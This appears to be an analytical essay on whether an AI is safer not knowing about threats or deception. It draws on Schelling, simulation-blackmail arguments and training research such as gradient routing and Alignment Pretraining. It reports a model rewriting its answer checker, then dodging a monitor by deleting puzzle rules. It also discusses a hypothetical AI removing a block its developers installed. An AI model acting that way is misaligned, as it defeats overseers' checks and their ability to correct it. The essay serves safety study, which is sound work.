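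Suppose a hospital's only supplier of a dialysis fluid considers threatening to stop deliveries unless the hospital pays a surcharge of 3. Stopping would lose the hospital 10 and the supplier 4. Since the supplier wouldn't want to carry out the threat, it has to commit itself in advance, perhaps by promising the fluid to another buyer if the surcharge hasn't arrived by Friday. A mind that understands the threat will pay the surcharge, because losing 3 is better than losing 10, while one that can't understand it will keep paying the usual price. Each cell gives the hospital's result first and the supplier's second.

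| | Supplier thinks the mind understands threats | Supplier thinks it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Mind understands | −3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Mind can't understand | −10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If the supplier always knows the truth, a mind that can't understand threats is better off by 3, because the supplier doesn't bother to threaten it. If the supplier doesn't know about the inability, it makes the threat, and the hospital loses 10 instead of 3. Schelling notes that genuine ignorance may be the best defence because it is the most convincing, but that both sides lose if the other side isn't convinced. The supplier also has to be convinced before it commits itself, since, as Schelling points out, being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good.

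Real suppliers would often be unsure whether the mind can understand a threat. If a supplier puts the chance that it can't at q, the supplier expects to gain 3(1 − q) − 4q by making the threat, which is positive as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43%. The mind can do a similar calculation before it edits itself. If some suppliers will know about the inability and the rest will threaten the mind regardless, the edit leaves the mind better off only if more than 70% of suppliers know.

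Within each column of the table, the supplier's belief stays the same, and the mind never does worse by understanding. It benefits from the supplier's belief that it can't understand, whether or not that belief is true. *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) proves more generally that a player can't be worse off at equilibrium if that player's information becomes more detailed and no one else's changes. Ideally, the mind would understand threats while everyone else believed it couldn't. A digital mind whose thoughts others can read might not be able to keep that secret, but it could prove a real inability more easily than a person could. The proof would have to rule out suppressed knowledge, which is hard even in today's models.

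The mind also has to remain unable to understand the threat once it arrives. The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have developed models of games with unawareness, in which a player may never have thought of some possibility and so can't even wonder whether it is likely. In effect, each player may see a different game. The supplier sees an order, a threat and a decision about whether to pay, while the mind sees only an order. To predict what the mind will do, the supplier has to work out which game the mind sees.

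But players can become aware of new possibilities as they play. The supplier could explain that there will be no fluid without the surcharge, and a mind that had merely never thought about threats would then understand and pay. To be protected, the mind must be unable to learn what a threat is, even when someone explains it.

Schelling describes other protections that don't require anyone to be ignorant. A time lock on a vault stops a bank clerk from opening it for a robber, even if she fully understands his threat. Police officers can write a car's number on a numbered ticket before they speak to the driver, so a threat from the driver comes too late. Trade negotiators whose instructions cover only cheese and cars can't officially acknowledge a threat about some other tariff. The negotiators' case is the closest to an excision, but their government can still hear the threat and think about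 it.

### Distant superintelligences

Some writers have proposed ignorance as a defence against a blackmailer whom the target could never meet. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that is too far away to affect Earth directly. It could still simulate many AIs like one built on Earth. If the AI on Earth believed these simulations existed and couldn't distinguish itself from them, it might conclude that it was probably one of them.

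That would matter if the AI's goals referred to whatever causes its experiences. For example, an AI that is supposed to do what its programmers want has to work out who is typing. If it decides that a distant superintelligence is probably producing the keystrokes, it may start to serve that superintelligence instead.

*Probable environment hacking*, a version of the same article, gives the conditions under which this attack should work by default. The AI must reason about the causes of its experiences, and its goals must be vulnerable to changes in its beliefs about its surroundings. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care what happens here and to use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory considers that others may predict its choices by modelling its reasoning. A distant superintelligence might therefore run the simulations because the AI on Earth could work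 out that it would.

The superintelligence never contacts Earth in this story. The damage comes from the AI's own model of it, so an AI that never models distant superintelligences is safe from the attack. The article recommends that developers try to keep AIs from thinking about the subject at all unless they are fully autonomous, because such thinking also creates many other security problems.

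Ignorance is a better defense here than against the dialysis supplier. A superintelligence that simulated the AI accurately enough to fool it would also discover that the AI couldn't think about simulators, so it would know the attack was pointless. If it went ahead anyway, it could mistreat its simulated copies but couldn't influence the original.

How persuasive the AI would find the simulation argument depends on how it calculates the chance that it is a copy. It might see a one-in-a-million chance that some superintelligence is running a trillion copies of it. If it compares the million copies it expects to exist with the one original, it will conclude that it is almost certainly a copy. If it instead considers first whether the superintelligence exists, and only then which copy it might be, the chance that it is a copy stays at about one in a million.

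In the forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, the blogger Lorec accepts the danger but rejects the remedy. One commenter doubts the danger as well, and argues that for every possible superintelligence that wants the AI to do something, there could be others that want the opposite, so the AI has no reason to obey any particular one. The AI also can't find out what a blackmailer wants, because no message can reach the original on Earth, and the copies must have the same experiences as the original, so they can't receive messages either.

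A reply suggests that the AI could look for hints, as people do with someone who won't speak plainly, but warns that this would be as unwise as bargaining with demons. The commenter answers that an AI that received real hints would know it was in a simulation. These objections give an AI that reasons well good reason to ignore the blackmailer. They are less reassuring about an AI that reasons badly, and its developers may not know in advance which kind they have built.

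Making an AI unable to think about simulators could also remove a useful way to influence it. According to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the idea that people could use simulation arguments to persuade a hostile AI to leave them alive dates back to 2007.

### A mind that finds the block

Lorec objects that an intelligent enough AI would remove the block. Lorec imagines a limited superintelligence with good values that reads *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about hackers fighting a stranger whose delayed replies suggest he may not be on Earth. The AI realises that it can't be sure who is behind its own instructions either. Because it cares about humanity, it tries to verify that its creators are human, and notices that its thinking fails in a strange way whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences.

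The AI may correctly see that its creators seem to have installed the block to protect it. But a hostile superintelligence that had already taken control could have installed the same block and be posing as humanity. To rule this out, the AI removes the block. It then has to develop its own defences against manipulation, which its developers have done nothing to shape. Lorec would rather align those defences from the start, so that the AI would have no reason to undo the work, but admits to having no idea how.

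A full epistemic exclusion would include not wanting to remove the block. In Lorec's example, the wish to be sure of serving real people outweighs that preference.

The example also works only if the block is leaky, because an AI that truly couldn't think about distant superintelligences couldn't suspect one of tampering with it. But such an AI might still notice that some of its thoughts stopped for no apparent reason, and suspect an ordinary hacker. That could be enough to make it investigate, so a tighter block wouldn't fully answer Lorec.

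A better answer is that the block may be evidence that the AI's real developers are in control. Suppose the AI starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that they are. If developers would install such a block half the time and a hostile superintelligence only one time in 20, finding the block should raise those odds to 10,000 to 1. Different numbers could lower them, but a superintelligence that hasn't yet gained control needs the AI to think about it, so the block would hinder it, and only one that already had control would have a reason to install it.

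Lorec could reply that a 1-in-10,000 chance is still too high with humanity's future at stake. But removing the block is dangerous too, because it exposes an uncorrupted AI to the attack its developers feared. Removing it also proves little, since an intruder who could install a block could probably alter the reasoning the AI would use to inspect what was behind it. An AI that took both dangers seriously would look for outside evidence first, perhaps by asking to see its developers' records. Lorec acknowledges that this is only one scenario and that generalising from it is open to obvious objections.

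The argument might seem not to apply to a block the mind installed itself, because the mind can know who put it there. Before its edit, the purchasing mind could write down what it was about to remove and why, sign the note with a secret key and leave a copy with an auditor. When it later found it couldn't follow a thought about a supplier's motives, it could read the note and get back to work.

This would work for many subjects, but it is harder with deception. To decide whether to trust the note, the mind has to consider how someone might have forged it, which takes the reasoning it removed. It can check the signature, since that is only arithmetic, but it may not think to ask whether somebody stole the key, so it would have to rely on the auditor for that. A mind that had removed only its reasoning about distant superintelligences could still investigate a forgery on Earth. But no note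 could prove to it that it wasn't in a simulation, because a simulator could fake the note, the key and the auditor.

A genuine note also doesn't prove that the edit was wise or is still needed. A dishonest supplier might have talked the mind into it, or the operator might since have stopped punishing thoughts. The mind would be safer if the note also listed what would justify reversing the edit and named someone else who could reverse it.

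### When ignorance protects

Schelling's defence against threats depends on publicity. An extortionist needs his target to understand him, so he has less reason to approach the purchasing mind if he knows it can't understand threats. Publicizing that the mind can't understand deception would make fraud worse, because a fraudster needs his target not to understand what he is doing. Dishonest suppliers would have more reason to send it invoices.

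Ignorance can protect a mind only from harms that depend on its understanding something, such as threats, temptations and imagined blackmailers. A forged delivery note does its damage whether or not the mind understands forgery. For ignorance to protect against another party's threat, that party must also learn of the ignorance in time and have no easy substitute for the threat. A supplier who couldn't threaten a mind that does a hospital's purchasing might threaten the hospital's finance director instead.

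The excluded subject should also have few other uses. A hospital buyer can do its job without thinking about distant superintelligences, and would probably lose little by being unable to. The ability to think about threats is harder to give up. A clause that charges interest on late payments is a mild, useful threat, and a mind that couldn't understand it might never see why it should pay an honest supplier on time.

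## Keeping recognition without the ability to act on it

The purchasing mind would ideally lose only its ability to plan deceptions and still recognise the deceptions of others. This is hard because a mind that blocks a kind of thought needs a way to tell which thoughts to block.

### What a censor has to know

Freud thought a censor inside the mind keeps unacceptable wishes out of consciousness and lets them into dreams only in disguise. He compared it to wartime press censorship, where blank spaces showed readers where the censor had cut, and cautious writers softened their articles in advance.

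In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that Freud's censor has to know which wishes are shameful in order to hold them back and let harmless ones through. When a patient changes the subject just as the analyst gets close to the truth, something in the patient must recognise how close the analyst is. Sartre concluded that Freud had only moved the knowledge to another part of the person, who was really deceiving himself, which Sartre called bad faith. Some scholars think he misread Freud, who later replaced this picture of the mind, but the point that a filter must recognise what it blocks doesn't depend on Freud.

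How much a filter has to know remains an open question. A sniffer dog can find explosives without any idea of how to build a bomb. Censors of language models can also work with very little knowledge. *Position* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information and build datasets of keywords. A reader could learn from such a keyword list what worries the censors, but not the forbidden subjects themselves.

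The psychologist Daniel Wegner found signs of a similar filter in people. In 1987, he and his colleagues asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. The students kept ringing the bell, and when they were later told to think about white bears, they thought of them more often than students who had been free to think about them from the start.

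Wegner later proposed that suppression uses two processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has come back, so it has to keep some record of the thought. If the person is tired or busy, the search falters while the check carries on, and the thought returns more easily.

The rebound has replicated fairly well. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street pooled the existing experiments in 2001 and found a small to moderate effect. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found it again in 2020, but in their analysis a thought became more frequent during suppression only when people also had another demanding task. Suppression doesn't always backfire. In experiments by Michael Anderson and his colleagues, people who repeatedly stopped themselves from recalling a memory later found it harder to recall, though not every laboratory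 has reproduced this.

When a mind suppresses its reasoning about deception, the filter that does the suppressing therefore keeps some knowledge of deception. Deleting the reasoning removes the need for a filter, because the thoughts no longer arise, but it also leaves the mind unable to recognise deception by a supplier. Unfamiliar words can sometimes warn it, as they did for medicine, but a forged delivery note uses familiar words and so gives no such warning.

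### Learning bad examples under a label

A developer can keep bad examples in a model's training data and label them as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models with 124 million parameters. They tried to prevent toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code. In their most successful method, conditional training, they put a marker before each sentence or line of code to label it as good or bad. To generate new text, they started the model with the good marker.

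The average toxicity of the models' writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Filtering out the bad documents also worked well, but for personal information and code it weakened the models' general abilities more than any other method. Labels worked better when the model had them from the start. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway. No method made the models secure, though. When another language model searched for prompts that would bring out bad text, it was still finding more effective ones after ten rounds.

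Korbak and colleagues measured what their models wrote but did not test what they could recognise. In principle, labelled training also lets a model recognise bad text. The model learns how probable a text is under each label, and Bayes' rule converts these probabilities into the probability that the text is bad.

Suppose that 2% of delivery notes are forged, and that all the signatures slant the same way on 30% of forged notes and 1% of genuine ones. A note whose signatures all slant the same way then has a 38% chance of being forged, which is a good reason to telephone the porter. But a forger could learn from the same figures to vary the slant. The mind has learned from the same examples both to recognise forgeries and to write better ones, and only its choice of label keeps it from writing them.

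Maini and colleagues used a label to steer their model away from harmful text. They inserted the label, a warning marker, at random points in harmful training passages so that the model learned to expect it there. As the model wrote, software compared several continuations and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model trained on the markers only after pretraining.

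Sam and colleagues found that this alarm usually worked best when the markers were present from the start of pretraining, though these models also refused slightly more harmless requests. However, models trained first on safe text, with the markers introduced later, better resisted an attack in which software optimised a string of characters to make the model comply.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as bad, and a label on a single example can mislead. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that a model can start to misbehave after fine-tuning on answers that were proper in their original context. For example, a purchasing mind might learn from good examples not to ask about a patient's confidential medicines, then stop asking about deliveries in general.

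Labels preserve more understanding than any other arrangement, but they offer no protection if somebody steals the mind, because the thief can supply the bad marker.

### Storing the domain in a removable part

A developer could instead confine a domain to one part of a model that someone can switch off or remove. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the basic technique, in which chosen training data can change only chosen weights. In one experiment, the researchers routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They removed that part and retrained the model on some virology text. Even then, its loss was 0.182 higher on text about hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on general text, so the removed part had evidently learned much more than the 20 words.

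*Beyond Data Filtering* improved on this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved a small share of the weights for biology, and biology articles could change only those weights. They switched the reserved weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

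The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to relearn biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology through representation misdirection needed only 50. The first model's training method also made it slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had received 5% to 6% less training.

The reserved weights also absorb unlabelled material. In another experiment, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to one part of a bilingual model but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed that part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data.

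In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with separate parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each of which a developer can switch on or off. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a part off had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data, and one training run replaced five.

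When the researchers labelled only half the data, the removable parts worked better than filtering. On the removed subjects, the model performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible if the unwanted subject overlaps heavily with wanted ones, as deception does with auditing. They also don't know whether post-training would blur the separation.

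These studies count removal as a success if the model predicts text on the removed subject badly, and they don't test whether it can still recognise the subject. With its deception part off, the purchasing mind would probably be as easy to fool as a mind that had never learned about deception. Switching the part back on would let it plan deceptions again, so it would have to know when to do that, which requires the recognition it lacks while the part is off.

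Random checks would avoid the problem. Suppose the hospital switches the part on for a randomly chosen 10% of invoices, while a person supervises. The chance that it examines at least one of a cheating supplier's n invoices is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 52% after seven invoices and 90% after 22. Nobody has to suspect anything first, but the hospital may pay for a good deal of missing equipment in the meantime.

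Developers also have to reserve the removable part before the model learns the subject. The purchasing mind has already learned about deception, and that knowledge is probably spread throughout its weights. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show how to add such a part to a trained model, but the part collects only what the model learns afterwards.

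Their experiment also suggests that an operator who punishes every deceptive plan he can see may teach the mind to make plans he can't see. They gave a model with 8 billion parameters arithmetic puzzles and let it rewrite the code that checked its answers. A monitor could catch only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passed. When the researchers penalised the cheats it caught, the model stopped cheating that way, but on about 26% of attempts it deleted one of the puzzle's rules from the check instead. In another version, they left the reward unchanged and let training on the caught cheats change only the removable part. Once they removed that part, cheating of every kind almost disappeared.

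### Relying on a guard

The purchasing mind could also give up recognising deception and let a guard do it, either a specialist program or another mind. The dangerous knowledge would still exist in the world. Training a sniffer dog, for example, requires real explosives, even though the dog doesn't know how to make a bomb.

The same is true of software guards. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) concerns a guard that reads a language model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. To train such guards, the researchers needed many harmful answers. They took 8,338 from an existing collection and generated more with an uncensored language model, for a total of 14,064. Three existing moderation tools voted on which answers were harmful. The guard's training therefore depended on a model that produced the kind of answer the guard would later block.

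How much recognition a guard preserves depends on which invoices it reads. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are fraudulent, and the guard catches 90% of the frauds it reads but also flags 5% of honest invoices. If it reads everything, it catches 18 frauds and raises 49 false alarms. If it reads only the invoices the mind finds odd, and those include 30% of the frauds, it reads six frauds and catches five or six. The hospital should therefore send it every invoice, even though someone other than the purchasing mind must then sort through 67 alarms, because that mind can't tell a good accusation of fraud from a bad one.

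The mind also has to trust the guard. If the guard answers only "pay" or "don't pay", anyone who corrupts it can direct the hospital's money. If the guard explains its reasons, the mind may not understand them, or it may understand them well enough to relearn how to deceive, since even models trained on filtered data can use hazardous facts from a prompt.

A guard can also be unavailable or badly suited to its user. When commercial safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators, they could use another model, but a hospital that relied on a single guard might have no alternative.

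### A crude model that can notice but not plan

A crude model of deception might let the mind notice a fraud without being able to plan one. The model could consist of a few facts, for example that suppliers sometimes bill for goods they never sent and that the records may look normal when they do. These facts would let the mind stop a payment and call a person. The behaviorist genie's crude models of minds follow the same principle.

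There is little direct evidence that a model can recognize harm while lacking the skill to cause it. The experiments by Sam and colleagues come closest, since early exposure to rewritten harmful passages made it easier for probes to distinguish safe text from harmful text. But they tested whether their models would comply with harmful requests, not whether the models had lost the skill to carry them out, and a model that explains why a fraud is wrong may also be able to commit it.

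A recogniser can also become a planner if the mind may use it freely. Suppose the mind can't devise a forgery but can alter a genuine delivery note at random, and that one alteration in 1,000 both raises the bill and gets past its own recogniser. If it tries 1,000 alterations, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one forgery that works, without understanding forgery. Limiting it to ten runs of the recogniser would reduce that chance to about 1%. The hospital could go further and let the recogniser read only documents that arrive from outside, so that the mind couldn't use it to check its own work.

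This problem is why the recogniser should be crude. A specific warning, such as "the date is wrong", would show the mind what to change next in a forgery, whereas a bare "ask somebody" would give it little help. But a skilled supplier could fool a crude recogniser more easily, and the mind wouldn't understand how he had done it. The mind would need to keep simple rules, such as counting the boxes.

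### Whether to remove writing about misaligned AI

AI developers face a version of this choice when they decide whether to train language models on text about AIs that misbehave. The web text that models learn from covers films about murderous computers and research on how a real AI might deceive its developers. A model that learns to predict bad behavior from AIs might behave badly itself when somebody tells it that it is an AI.

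*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026; first released December 2025) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent machines and creatures, which cut 9.3% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well in them for the other.

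The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training. The artificial documents covered the situations in the questions based on articles, but not those based on a textbook.

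| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. A model given both treatments did about as well as the one given only good examples, so filtering added little to the examples. The harm from bad stories is less certain. Guessing would score 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show that the model preferred bad actions, and the extra bad stories made no difference on the textbook questions.

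The advantage of good examples persisted after post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

The effect of bad stories after post-training seems to depend on when the model reads them. In the first version of the study, the researchers added the stories only near the end of pretraining, and the finished model chose bad actions more often than the ordinary one (60% against 46%, without special instructions). In the 2026 version, another model that read them throughout pretraining behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues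 found with posts from 4chan.

In an online discussion of the first version, one commenter agreed that filtering would probably make models behave better at first, but expected it to cause trouble later. If a developer removes all text about reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating at a task, the model will try it less often. But it will probably discover it by chance at some point in training and be rewarded for it. Because much of the text explaining which actions developers would mind, and why, is gone, the model may then draw a much broader lesson from its success than it should, and be less likely to correct itself.

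One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. They worried mainly that a filtered model would understand AI poorly and so be worse at helping with safety research and advising policymakers. They preferred to add good examples, and the commenter was much happier with that.

The paper gives some support to this compromise. In many of the good documents, an AI considers a bad action before rejecting it, so the best-behaved model was trained on a good deal of text about misconduct and learned about temptation from cases where someone resisted it. The filtered model was trained on very little text about AIs in such situations and, as Tice and colleagues say, probably lacked information about the reasons an AI might have to do harm.

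But the study doesn't test the commenter's prediction. Each question spelled out the bad action and its alternative, whereas a model that stumbles on a way to cheat has to notice on its own that it is cheating. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models tasks with loopholes, reward them for exploiting the loopholes, and measure how far the misbehaviour spread and how often the models corrected it. Tice and colleagues did test whether good examples prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in general. The examples didn't help, so reading about well-behaved AIs isn't enough, though understanding may still matter.

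The study has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power. Another commenter suspected that good examples worked mainly because they resembled the questions, but the 6% score on the textbook questions suggests that the examples taught something more general.

Later work doesn't settle whether developers should remove the whole subject. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had already noted that harmful pretraining data sometimes makes a model safer and sometimes less safe. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) supports a narrower kind of filtering, in which software predicts which fine-tuning data will make a model misbehave and removes it. On ordinary conversations, this method added the least misbehaviour in all four models tested, though a simpler filter matched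 it on one. Tice and colleagues also see a case for removing some technical details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

A developer could treat deception in purchasing the same way. The training material could include stories of buyers who see how they might cheat and decide not to, and of buyers who catch a supplier cheating. It could leave out the hospital's audit schedule, so that the mind would understand fraud without knowing when it could get away with it.

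### Matching the arrangement to the threat

If the purchasing mind's main worry is dishonest suppliers, it should keep its knowledge of deception and learn it with labels. It could then recognise familiar frauds, work out what a supplier might try next, and follow an auditor's explanation. But this requires an operator who judges the mind by what it does.

The mind's present operator punishes plans whatever their purpose, so labels won't protect the mind. It should therefore rely on a guard whom the operator allows to think about fraud, and have the guard read every invoice. The mind should also keep a crude model of deception and its rule about counting boxes, in case the guard fails or is corrupted by a supplier. The mind would be wise to agree with the operator beforehand that "this may be a fraud" doesn't count as a plan.

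If the mind is more afraid that someone will steal and retrain it, the knowledge should be kept outside the working copy. A removable part would help only if the hospital took it out and stored it securely, since a thief who had the part could switch it back on. A guard on a separate computer would also work, and it could keep checking invoices.

A mind that distrusts its future self could keep a removable part, as long as someone else controls the switch that turns it on. It could use the part for supervised checks and do its ordinary work without it. If the mind controlled the switch itself, it would have to resist turning the part on just when it was least reliable.

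Extortion is different because any arrangement that helps the mind recognise a threat also makes the mind easier to threaten. A guard that can tell the mind to pay doesn't solve this. The hospital could let the guard report threats to the police but give it no say over payments, then make sure its suppliers know this.
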